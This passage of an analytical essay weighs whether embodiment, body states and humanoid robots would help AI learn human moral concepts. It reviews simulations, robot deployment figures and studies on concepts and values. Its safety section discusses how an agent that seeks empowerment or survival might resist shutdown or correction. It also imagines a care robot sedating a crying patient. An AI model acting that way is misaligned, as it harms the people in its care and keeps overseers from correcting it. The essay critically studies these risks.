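| Only sees the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Coupled to the partner's estimated need | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

The margins of error are wide. For the coupled agent that could not see the expression, they are 558 steps with training and 795 without, so it is uncertain whether training helped. The benefit is clearer for the coupled agent that could see the expression.

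This experiment shows that a body state could contribute labelled examples. The agent's own energy gave it as many as it needed, so nobody had to tell it which expression meant hunger. A robot might similarly learn something about human distress from its own distress.

The method worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. Members of one species are similar enough for this to be plausible. But a robot doesn't go pale when its battery runs low. Designers who wanted to give it human expressions would have to know which expression goes with which state, and they could use the same knowledge to teach a model directly, with captioned pictures of people in pain.

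There is also a risk in responding to expressions. What the agent reduces is its estimate of the partner's need. In the simulation, it could change the partner's expression only by feeding it or letting it go hungry. A care robot would have other options, such as sedating a patient who keeps crying. (The patient is an illustration.)

The roboticist Minoru Asada has proposed giving robots artificial pain, in the hope that empathy and morality could develop from it. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that the robot would also have to recognise pain in others and have a reason to reduce it. If its designers supply that reason by adding other people's pain to the robot's reward, it is unclear how much the robot's own pain contributes. An agent whose reward depended only on its partner's drive might look after its partner very well, but it might also let its own battery run out.

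### Whether having something to lose changes a concept

Yoshida and Man measured their agents' behaviour but did not examine their concepts. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, came closer to concept learning with a network that sorted pictures, including handwritten digits. The digits it recognised could affect its learning rate, which determines how much each new example changes the network. Digits five to nine raised the rate, and zero to four lowered it.

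At regular intervals, such as every hundred pictures, the network could "ingest" the digit it was shown or reject it. It chose by testing on recent pictures whether the new learning rate would make it more accurate. Man and colleagues compare this to a person who has to tell coffee from beer and also needs to drink now and then to stay suitably alert.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a zero was labeled "nine" and every picture of a nine was labeled "zero". When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating network. With 500 swaps in each pass through the pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

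The advantage may have little to do with vulnerability. A network that can raise its learning rate when labels change should do better than one that can't, even if it never "eats" a digit. Man and colleagues compared their network with networks whose learning rate was fixed or changed randomly, but not with standard methods that adjust learning automatically. In their published pseudocode, the effect of a digit also depends on how the network classifies it. A mistake therefore never has an unexpected effect, as it does when someone eats a poisonous mushroom that looks edible.

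Moral concepts also probably shouldn't be this adaptable. Sotala argued for tying concepts to the body partly because bodily rewards would keep them stable. In this experiment, a picture's effect on the network changed along with its label, whereas a hot pan burns whatever people call it. If people began to call cruelty "kindness", a learner that quickly followed the new labels would be less safe than one that resisted them.

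### From staying alive to caring for others

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that agents might come to care for others without designers adding others' needs to their reward. They start from two features of living in the physical world: vulnerability, since events can damage an agent's senses, movements or decision-making, and mortality, since an agent can't return from some states. A jar that has broken on the floor, for example, is much harder to restore than one that has only lost its lid. They propose that a fatal mistake has to be final from the agent's own point of view.

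An agent that has to survive for a long time among unknown dangers should keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore expect it to seek empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect its future. In the usual formula,

E = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's choice of actions over some period, and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways of choosing actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

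For example, a robot in an open room that can roll one step in any of four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so it can reach only three different states and has about 1.6 bits. It has 0 bits if it is locked in a tight cupboard or dead, because nothing it does then makes any difference. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid both confinement and death without any separate instruction to do so.

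Christov-Moore and colleagues describe two ways an agent that protects its own body state could come to care about others. Other agents can give it more options, for example by sharing resources and information, so protecting them becomes "instrumentally valuable". The agent also can't draw a sharp line between itself and its surroundings, and may come to treat partners that reliably coordinate with it as part of itself.

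The first route gives a robot reason to care about others only while they are useful to it. A technician who repairs a care robot has a large effect on the robot's future, while a bedridden patient has almost none. If the robot could save only one of them from a fire, protecting its own empowerment would mean saving the technician. If other robots took over the repairs, it might have no reason to save either. As such machines become more capable, they will need people less, so this kind of care would be weakest where people depend on it most.

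The second route has a similar gap. Christov-Moore and colleagues name eldercare as one use for caring machines, but a person with dementia may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate with anyone. Newborns can't coordinate reliably either, yet their parents look after them, so reliable coordination doesn't determine whom people care about.

The evidence Christov-Moore and colleagues cite does not close these gaps. In one simulation, an agent that sought a wide variety of future actions and states gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. But this happened when the pet's states counted toward the variety the agent sought. Yoshida and Man's result, which they also cite, supports their view that an agent helps when its interests extend to others, but in both cases the designers had extended those interests. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave it to future work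 to test whether seeking empowerment leads to care.

Their point about irreversible actions is more promising for safety. An agent that has learned that some losses are permanent might avoid drastic gambles, even ones with a large expected reward. But machines and people can lose different things permanently. Poisoning a river takes many options away from the people who drink from it, but perhaps none from a robot. Similarly, Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an embodied agent to look after the environment it depends on, but that may not be the environment people need, since a robot that water destroys might be safest in a desert.

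### A drive to survive as a safety problem

A machine with a body state to protect may also protect it from its owners. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to preserve themselves whatever their goals, because a system that no longer runs can't achieve anything. If he is right, some drive to survive may appear without a body. Adding survival as a goal in its own right could still increase the risk, since the machine would have a reason to keep running after it had finished its task.

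This problem is more serious for some designs than others. With Keramati and Gutkin's reward, an agent whose energy is exactly at its set point can't expect any further net gain, so it loses nothing by being switched off, as long as its reward counts nothing that happens afterwards. A hungry agent may try to eat before being switched off. An agent that seeks empowerment loses all of it when switched off, unless it expects someone to switch it on again. Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent that tries to persist over long periods, so their design has the greater problem.

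They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous. They also think a vulnerable agent may be more willing to accept correction because it shares some of our priorities. That is possible, but people with very similar needs often fight over food and land precisely because they need the same things. People and robots that both depend on electricity could fight over it for the same reason.

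At the end of their paper on the digit network, Man and colleagues ask what could go wrong with robots "optimized for self-preservation". The solution they mention is to give the machines more feelings, so that they can understand other beings' self-interest and have empathy. The later food-sharing results make this solution look incomplete. The uncoupled Possessor had exact information about its partner's need, which is a simple form of understanding, but let the partner starve. If empathy also means treating another's distress as one's own, designers still have to build that in and make sure it outweighs self-preservation when the two conflict.

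### Whether the variable is pain or only a number

In all of these experiments, the agent's need is a number in a computer's memory. A phone also measures its battery level and dims its screen when the battery is low, but few people would say that it is hungry. Supporters of internal embodiment therefore need to explain what separates a body state from any other number.

Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems for keeping arbitrary values within a range when those values didn't affect how the systems operated. Yoshida and Man similarly define vulnerability as a vicious circle in which an agent in bad condition becomes less able to look after itself. Of their three simulated worlds, only the open field clearly has this feature, because agents there stop moving when their energy falls too low. In the other two, a hungry Possessor can act as well as a full one until the episode ends. Coupling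 led to helping in all three worlds, so helping evidently didn't depend on vulnerability in this sense.

An agent may feel nothing even when the number representing its body state has real consequences. Man and Damasio's case does not depend on the agent having feelings. Nerdist quotes them as writing that robots might benefit from acting "as if they have feeling", even if they never have full inner experience in the human sense.

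Acting as if it feels pain may be enough for an agent to learn which situations belong together. The penalty that led a learner to group the hot pan with the knife would have worked the same way whether or not the learner felt pain. Feeling would matter more if the concept of harm includes knowing what pain is like. People born unable to feel pain evidently manage largely without that knowledge, though they have other feelings to draw on.

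A single number is also a poor model of human pain. Pain can throb, linger or get worse with fear, and people accept it from a dentist but not from a mugger. An agent that represented harm only as a drop in one variable might treat a vaccination and a stabbing as the same kind of harm. Engineers could build a more detailed signal, but they would have to learn from people how pain behaves, and much of that information is in the text language models already learn from.

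It also matters whether the variable is pain or only a number. If it is only a number, software can easily supply it, and whoever controls the software can change it. If it is pain, the machine's builders would be causing suffering to teach the machine about harm, and they would need to justify that.

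## Humanoid bodies in work and social tasks

Companies have built thousands of humanoid robots, mostly for practical reasons. People made doors, stairs, tools and kitchens to suit their bodies, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out, so a robot with a similar body can use them without anyone rebuilding the house. Jacob Cannell gave much the same reason in 2015. If these robots also learned human moral concepts on the job, the proposal would cost little extra, because companies would already be paying for the bodies.

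### How human the shape has to be

In a factory, the case for a humanoid robot depends on how often the work changes. A fixed robotic arm can complete a cycle in as little as 10 seconds. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that humanoid robots called Kuavo need 35 to 40 seconds to load a part in a Chinese wheel-bearing workshop, while a skilled worker needs about 15. But smaller manufacturers often switch between products, and a fixed arm can't adapt directly when the tools change. For them, a slower machine that adapts more easily may be the better purchase.

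A robot needs legs to climb stairs, but not for many jobs. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a robot called Reflex that answers the door of an industrial unit in Brooklyn. It is two metres tall, with jointed arms, pincers for hands and a wheeled pedestal instead of legs. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that the Chinese company Galbot also launched a two-armed robot on wheels in 2026, designed for heavy loads.

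The practical argument therefore mainly supports giving robots arms that can reach what human arms reach. It gives no reason to add hunger, pain or nausea, and most buyers would probably prefer a robot without them.

### What humanoids do in 2026

Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% were for entertainment, research and producing training data. Service work, such as guiding visitors, accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% (roughly 2,900 robots), and warehouses and logistics for 5% (roughly 1,100).

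TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the same period. The two firms may define their categories differently, but Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37%.

Other estimates for 2025 suggest that few humanoids did ordinary work. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of that year's deployments. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) estimates that manufacturers made over 20,000 humanoids and that only about 10% went into real-world use, mostly in small trials. Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robotic hands, also put the number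 of working machines in the low thousands, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu. O budoucnosti ale rozhodnou jejich ruce*.

The International Federation of Robotics gives a lower total of about 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025, because it counted sales for industrial and professional use (Kitson, 2026, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*). Even among these, most went to institutions and companies that wanted to develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026).

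A Figure 02 robot positioned sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during a ten-month trial in 2025. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to BMW's account in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The Kuavo workshop's 15 robots ran for about 1,000 hours combined in their first year and now succeed more than 98% of the time. Tesla has started factory production of its Optimus robot, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's units will stay inside the company for tests and data collection.

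Humanoid robot companies can also have little revenue. Agility Robotics listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis by the investment site Nexithon Technologies, reports that Agility had $174,362 in revenue and sold no robots in the first half of that year. It adds that the company's filing shows three robots at its main customer and an order for 1,000 more that will ship in 2027.

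Robots are less advanced at housework. Figure, the company that made BMW's robot, tested its newest system in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots completed 56% of the trials, which involved tidying a living room, folding towels or making a bed. These are the company's own results, and Gulf News notes that they have not had independent peer review.

Some home robots also depend on remote human operators. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early test by journalists in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all of NEO's movements. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. 1X says NEO will do basic chores by itself, and an employee can guide it through harder ones. Interact Analysis expects most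 humanoids to remain only partly autonomous in the near term.

### Simulation, remote control and recordings of people

Chatbots could learn from existing text, but robot makers had no comparable collection of movement data. Most now produce their own data or simulate it.

Simulation is the fastest method, but it can produce what Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls a "blind gymnast". This robot performs a practised routine well until it meets something the simulation left out, such as a kerb or a small child.

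A company can also record a robot while a person controls it remotely. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai, where people remotely control robots in rooms that include a mock convenience store. In *Почему человекоподобные роботы плохо продаются*, Южаков describes a training centre in Liuzhou, China, where about a hundred robots learned to sort boxes, pack noodles and make coffee. They did simple tasks at about 20% of human speed, and an inexperienced trainer might need 300 attempts to record one usable movement. Южаков chairs a Russian robot maker, so he knows the industry well but has a stake in it.

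Other companies record people directly. A San Francisco startup called Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they do their jobs, and runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear them too. Figure trained its household system on recordings of human behaviour before teaching it the three tasks. The system completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version that had the same task-specific training but not the recordings.

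If that result holds up, it counts against the claim that an AI needs its own body. A body should matter most in physical tasks, yet the robots became much better at them by learning from human bodies.

### What the work teaches about right and wrong

When a robot learns by imitation, a program typically stores the robot's camera images and how the operator moved its joints. A network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. The training signal is the difference between the network's movements and the operator's.

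The recordings a robot learns from leave out the human operator's reasons. For example, an operator may stop the robot's arm because a child is running past. The recording shows the child and the pause, and after enough similar recordings, the robot might learn to pause for children. But it could still swing its arm at a dog, because nobody told it that the pause was meant to prevent an injury.

Most current jobs for humanoid robots contain few such moments. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for its trial, and a robot that works away from people has nobody to hurt. A robot that loads bearings gets frequent feedback on how well it loads them, but it has no reason to learn what fairness is. A robot that performs kung fu for an audience may learn only how to stay upright.

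Work in homes involves more moral situations, but when an operator controls the robot, the operator also makes the moral choices. An operator guiding NEO as it wipes a kitchen table may see private letters and decide not to read them, but NEO would learn at most how to wipe around them.

*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* (2026) argues that the large models behind chatbots and many new robots are "ethically agnostic" however much text they are trained on, and that putting such a model into a robot doesn't solve this. It holds that people become sensitive to right and wrong because they develop in a body, learn from others and know that they are limited and will die. The article therefore proposes robots with more brain-like hardware that would learn through development and social interaction, which is close to the childhood Sotala describes.

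No experiment supports this hypothesis. The article also treats intelligence and ethics as independent, so a robot with a long upbringing might still turn out clever but indifferent. The article is right, though, that current robots get little social upbringing. They practise grasping thousands of times, but their makers have much less reason to let them practise social skills such as apologising.

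The World Economic Forum's *When AI gets a body* suggests how people could bring up a robot. It would learn from their smiles, frowns and raised voices, and from seeing them step away. People would also teach it deliberately, for instance by choosing the best of several possible actions. A hospital robot could gradually learn a bedside manner this way. The article reports no results, and the reactions it lists are ambiguous. Someone might step away from a robot because they find it rude or because they need to be somewhere else.

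### Helping someone get dressed

This invented example shows which signals a robot could learn from in care work. An 85-year-old woman with a stiff shoulder needs help putting on a cardigan. Her daughter has bought her a robot with hands like NEO's. Vargas (2026) says in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force.

| What happens | What the robot senses | What it also needs to know |
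|---|---|---|
| The sleeve stops moving | More force on its fingers | Whether the cloth or her shoulder is resisting |
| Her daughter connects remotely while she is half undressed | The same view as before, plus a new connection | Whether she minds her daughter seeing her |
| She pulls her arm back | Movement and a tug on the cloth | Whether she is in pain, adjusting her position or refusing |

Being careful depends most on the robot's body. Suppose a robot is helping a woman put on a shirt and her arm stops moving through the sleeve. If the cuff has caught on her thumb, the robot can free her thumb and continue, but if her shoulder has reached its limit, the robot must stop. The force on its fingers could be the same in both cases, so it also has to watch her face and listen. Robotic hands are far less sensitive than human ones. People can find a single grain of sand by touch and feel small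 differences in temperature, so a human helper would notice if her arm was cold.

It is harder for a robot to learn to be careful with a person than with a glass. If the robot crushes a glass, the signal is immediate and obvious, and someone can replace the glass. If it strains a person's shoulder, she may not feel the pain until the next morning. Unless someone told the robot the cause, it would have to connect her complaint with a movement it made the day before.

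The robot's body can sense almost nothing about privacy. Its cameras record the same picture of the woman whether or not her daughter is watching, but the woman may find one situation normal and the other humiliating. 1X promises to blur people in the images its employees see and to let owners mark rooms the robot must not enter. But as SMARTmania points out, a robot that can't enter the bathroom can't clean it either. Keeping the robot out of the woman's bedroom would also protect her privacy, but she would have to put on the cardigan by herself.

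The person who consents to remote control of NEO may not be the person it is touching. A 1X employee can take control only after the owner schedules a session and lets them in by voice or phone. In this example, the daughter owns the robot, so she could give permission without anyone asking her mother, the woman being dressed. Owners can also control NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, which would let the daughter dress her mother from another country. The lights where NEO's ears would be change colour when an employee is connected, but that helps the mother only if she knows what the colour means.

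The woman can also withdraw her consent when the robot has the cardigan only half on. Figure counted a household trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task, which is sensible for making a bed. If a company trained a dressing robot by the same standard, it would reward the robot for forcing the cardigan on and give it nothing for stopping when she said no.

The robot's body helps it notice resistance, but it needs other sources to understand what the resistance means. It can ask her, and it can learn from what people have said and written about illness, modesty and old age. A programmed pain signal might help it guess that her shoulder hurts, but knowing that she has arthritis would probably help more.

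### Testing a robot's sense of harm

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, as *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls. Large language models have changed this, since they can use rules in ordinary language. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, created a test called ASIMOV for what they call semantic safety. It concerns dangers that depend on what a situation means, whereas avoiding a collision may require only knowing where objects are. For example, carrying a cup of tea is safe in most places but dangerous above a baby. (The cup of tea is an illustration.)

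The researchers used the test to evaluate several widely used AI models. They also tried to improve the models' answers with constitutions, which are lists of rules for a model to follow. They had AI models write rules to prevent undesirable situations and then summarise those rules, instead of relying only on abstract laws written by people. They developed ways to amend a constitution automatically, which could improve the results for both machine-written and human-written rules.

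This work suggests that an AI doesn't need a body to share human moral concepts, because the rules are text and the models that write and apply them learned about injuries from human data. A rule such as "stop if the person asks you to" would cover the woman and her cardigan, provided the robot recognised that she had asked. But a model can give the right answer on a test and still control a robot's hand badly, so a good score wouldn't show that the robot could dress her safely.

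*MoralityGym* (2026) tests agents that must take a series of actions in simulated dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem. It assigns norms to each situation. When the potential victims are people and the agent can push someone or use a switch, the norms are to minimise harm to humans and to avoid personally harming a human. When the potential victims are robots, the corresponding norms protect robots. If the agent could sacrifice itself, avoiding harm to itself is also a norm.

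The designers decided whose harm matters in each scenario, including the agent's own. An agent with a body state to protect might avoid damaging itself without a norm against it, but it would still need a norm that protects the people on the tracks.

### How people respond to a robot in the room

A human-like body could also help an AI learn by changing how people treat it. Being in a scene rather than reading about it can strongly affect how people behave. Many more people pushed the man off the virtual footbridge than said they would in writing. People plausibly also react differently to a robot beside them than to a chatbot on a phone.

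Voice, touch, movement and social behaviour affect whether people accept humanoid robots, as do safety and technical performance, according to University of Potsdam research reported in inSüdthüringen's *Haushalt und Dienstleistung*. The study's first author, Katharina Kühne, also emphasised first impressions. Acceptance matters if an AI is to learn from people, because those who avoid a robot can't teach it much.

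There is some evidence that robots can benefit older people. Market Business News summarises a 2025 review of 41 studies on emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management. The reviewers reported benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. But these findings don't show that the robot's shape or physical presence caused the benefits. To test that, a study would have to compare the robot with a similar program on a screen, because some of the benefit may come from simply having something to talk to.

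In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like robot, a two-footed robot or a humanoid. The robot's resemblance to a human determined whether participants extended moral consideration to it, while their moral values shaped how they reasoned. Some judged the character of the person who mistreated the robot, and others thought more about the future.

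A humanoid might therefore receive moral lessons that a machine with another shape wouldn't. If someone kicked it in the street, bystanders might object and explain why, and it would see people treat an injury as a wrong. But the participants watched videos, so we can't infer from the experiment how they would have reacted to a robot in front of them. The experiment also concerned what people owe to robots rather than what they expect robots to do.

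### Different rules for robots

People may hold robots to different standards from humans. If so, a robot that learns from people's reactions will learn the standards for robots. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found evidence of different standards in a classic dilemma about sacrificing one person for the common good. People partly excuse a human who can't bring themselves to make the sacrifice, because they find the refusal understandable. But participants judged a robot adviser more favourably when it followed the norms that would apply to a robot making the choice itself, regardless of what they might expect of the human it was advising.

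Human advisers may also have made a better impression when they recommended the choice that served the common good. People seem to expect more of an adviser than of someone who has to act, so the result may be partly due to the adviser's role rather than to the adviser being a robot.

The dressing example shows how this could distort a moral concept. The woman may not mind being half undressed in front of a robot, any more than in front of a washing machine. The robot would get no frowns or complaints and might conclude that undressing isn't private. It might then let a plumber in while she is still half undressed. Her reactions would have accurately shown that she didn't mind the robot seeing her, but the robot would have wrongly applied them to other people.

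One could reply that a robot should learn exactly what people expect of robots, since it will always be a robot and moral concepts that suit its own place in society are more useful than ones that suit somebody else's. People's duties also depend on their roles. A nurse may see a patient undressed when a neighbour may not, and nobody thinks the nurse has the wrong concept of privacy. The World Economic Forum article similarly recommends that robots learn behaviour for their particular setting.

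This is a good argument about how robots should behave, and it also weakens the case for a humanoid childhood. A nurse knows what her patient's privacy means among neighbours because she is a neighbour when she goes home. A robot has no such experience. If it learned privacy only from people's reactions to it, it would know the exception for machines but not the rule that applies among people. It needs that rule whenever it gives advice or answers the door.

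Making a robot look more human might bring people's reactions to it closer to their reactions to each other. A woman it helps to dress might then feel embarrassed in front of it. This would teach the robot more about modesty but make it worse at helping her. The robot would learn by making her uncomfortable, although people have already written a great deal about modesty that it could learn from.

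Before a robot meets a person, it can learn human rules from text or by watching people deal with each other. The person's reactions could then teach it which rules that person wants to relax for a machine. This would reverse the order Sotala suggested, in which the AI might start out with a humanoid body.

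## Whether shared concepts lead to shared values

A robot that has learned what privacy means to people knows how to violate it as well as protect it. But the proposal to give an AI a body depends on the assumption that an AI with human-like concepts would act in line with them. The weaker claim that an AI can't share our values unless it first shares our concepts is easier to defend.

### Why concepts might have to come first

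Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. In one example, a young child and an adult want to divide some juice fairly. The child believes that a tall, thin glass contains more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If the adult pours equal amounts, the child may complain that this is unfair. A lecture about fairness won't settle the argument, because both of them already want equal shares and the child is missing the concept of volume.

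Gaps in a machine's concepts can be deadly. A car can't follow a rule against hitting pedestrians if it doesn't recognise them. Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of someone crossing the street without using a crosswalk.

A mismatch in concepts can also mislead an AI that learns people's values by watching them. In an example from Rane, Ho, Sucholutsky and Griffiths's *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), a person in a grid world walks to one of two goals, and an AI infers from the path which goal the person values more. But the other goal may be reachable only through notches that the person hasn't noticed. An AI that assumes the person knows about the notches will conclude that the person didn't want that goal.

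Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that half of all people prefer the goal behind the notch, and that half of each group notice notches. Out of 100 people, 50 prefer the open goal and walk to it. Another 25 prefer the hidden goal but miss the notch, so they walk to the open goal too. The chance that someone who walks there prefers the open goal is therefore 50/75, or about 67%. An AI that assumes everyone sees the notch would put that chance at 100%.

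Rane and colleagues think people should demand more evidence of shared concepts from an AI than from each other, partly because an AI lacks our bodies and experiences. They want to align concepts across all human senses, including smell, touch and balance. But the method they find most promising starts with a language model and then connects its words to pictures and robot sensors, whereas an AI raised like a child in a humanoid body would start with bodily experience.

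### A test with 50 actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a learner picks up human values more easily if it groups actions as people do. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. People rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and other people rated the similarity of the two actions in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

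The researchers then collected similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models and gave each set of scores to a simple learning program, which could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to that action's ethical rating. It practised with 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

To predict the rating of a new action, such a program relies on how similar the action is to those it has already tried. In a simple case with two known actions, the prediction is

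ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known ratings, s is the similarity between the two known actions, and c is the similarity of the new action to each of them. In this invented example, a neutral action has a rating of 0, stealing a coin has −40, and refusing to pay a taxi driver has −30, with s = 0.4. If the program considers stealing sweets fairly similar to both (c = 0.7), it predicts 0.7 × (−70)/1.4 = −35 and has good reason not to try it. If it sees little similarity (c = 0.1), it predicts only −5 and may steal the sweets to find out.

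The results mostly agreed with the theory. On new actions, programs with more human-like similarity scores tended to choose better actions and fewer bad ones, meaning actions that people rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ratings of other values. These are some of the correlations with how human-like the scores were:

| What people rated | Average rating of the chosen actions | Number of bad actions |
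|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |

A program that used people's own similarity scores made about 18 bad choices out of 1,000 on new actions, while one that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions made about 438.

During practice, programs with more human-like scores earned higher rewards for morality but also chose slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these bad actions were just below the cutoff, and that the programs chose far fewer terrible ones. The weaker correlations are also somewhat uncertain because they come from only 20 models, and the very small p-values seem to be based on counting repeated runs of the same model separately.

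The experiment supports the idea that human-like concepts make human values easier to learn. It doesn't show that these concepts make a learner care about those values, because the researchers supplied the motive by rewarding ethical actions. In the formula, reversing the sign of every rating reverses every prediction, so a program rewarded for cruelty would benefit from human-like concepts just as much. Wynn and colleagues call such concepts "helpful (although not sufficient)".

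Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models play the game directly by reading the actions and earlier rewards as text. Most of the models averaged fewer than one bad action per run. GPT-4 was one of these, although its similarity scores correlated with people's at only about 0.40, the highest of all the models. Wynn and colleagues presume that the models did well because their makers had trained them extensively to conform to human preferences. If that is right, the models behaved well in this game more because they were trained on values than because their concepts closely matched people's, and they did not need a body to do so.

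### Whether embodied AIs would have to share our morality

The philosopher Joe Cruz makes a much stronger argument. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, opposes what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which is that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is possible in principle but considers it unlikely in the real world. His argument has roughly four steps:

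1. An AI needs a body to be intelligent in the full sense that people are.
2. A being with a body has limited resources, needs to cooperate, and lives among tools and culture that others have made.
3. Human morality develops from these conditions.
4. Embodied AIs will therefore share our basic moral outlook, and their values will probably vary no more than people's do.

He counts an AI as embodied if it perceives and thinks about a virtual world as if it had a body there.

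The claim that an AI needs a body is harder to defend now than it was in 2019. Language models that have never controlled a body write software, solve difficult mathematical problems and discuss moral dilemmas at length. Cruz could reply that this is still what he calls isolated cognition, success in closed and idealised domains such as chess, but that seems a weak reply when these systems can discuss almost any subject. He has a better case if full intelligence includes acting in the physical world in real time, since robots still struggle to fold towels. But an AI could be dangerous without such physical skills.

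Cruz also suggests that people won't regard an AI as intelligent if its goals are too far from what they find acceptable. This makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition, since a system that people refuse to call intelligent could still design a weapon or empty a bank account. He also explicitly leaves aside special-purpose machines that people build for immoral ends.

The conditions in the second step don't require a body. A chatbot running in a data centre needs chips and electricity that others also want, relies on people to maintain it, and has learned from an enormous amount of human culture. If these conditions were enough to produce morality, they should produce it in the chatbot too.

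They are probably not enough either. Cruz explains that when two agents want the same resource, they may fight, deceive each other, divide it or change their goals. Each has to take the other into account, which raises questions of fairness and retribution. But an agent can also take others into account in order to exploit them, as a con artist does. Scarcity gives an agent a reason to predict what others will do, and cooperation gives it a reason to treat them well only while they are useful, as with agents that seek empowerment.

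Cruz's own example of dogs illustrates the problem. He considers them second only to people in open-ended intelligence because they respond to our emotions and are at home in our social world. Wolves have similar bodies, hunt in groups and compete for food, but few people would leave one alone with a baby. Cruz acknowledges that dogs came to live with us through natural selection and massive artificial selection. Dog breeders chose which animals had puppies, much as AI companies choose which behaviour to reward.

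He writes that embodied AIs would be aligned with us in the same way that people are aligned with one another. He doesn't claim that they would behave well, since people routinely do immoral things. Even if he is right about everything else, this is limited reassurance. Cruel people can usually harm only so many others because they get tired, need helpers and eventually die, but an AI with the same faults could run as thousands of copies.

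### People with the same bodies who behave differently

People with psychopathy have ordinary human bodies, but they have little empathy or remorse, and often lie, cheat and take advantage of others. If they also have ordinary moral concepts, then having a human body and human moral concepts is not enough to make someone behave decently.

An influential study by Blair suggests that something is missing from psychopaths' moral concepts. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, he found that people in psychiatric hospitals with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder struggled to tell moral transgressions from conventional ones. Hitting a classmate is a moral transgression, which most people would consider wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while talking in class is a conventional one. But patients who hope for release have a reason to condemn every transgression,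 which could also explain the result.

Studies of psychopathy that use sacrificial dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, have had contradictory results. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* cites a 2010 study by Cima and colleagues as one of those in which psychopathy did not influence people's decisions. In other studies, people with psychopathy were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others. The article's own experiment found that people with high levels of psychopathic traits differed from others in what they chose but not in what they judged to be right. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements.

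These dilemmas are a rather poor test of moral knowledge, because a kind person may also sacrifice one life for five. *Beyond Trolleyology* took a more direct approach, asking some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If people with more psychopathic traits simply misunderstood society's rules, those traits should have predicted answers to both questions equally well. The results suggested that these people differed in both their understanding of the rules and their personal standards. However, the participants were American online workers rather than violent offenders.

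People with psychopathy therefore probably know most of what others consider wrong, with some gaps, and care less about it, which makes them an imperfect example of knowing right from wrong without caring. The gaps may result from caring less, since a child who isn't bothered by another child's tears has less reason to learn what caused them. If so, caring helps people acquire moral concepts, and an AI that acquired them some other way might still not care.

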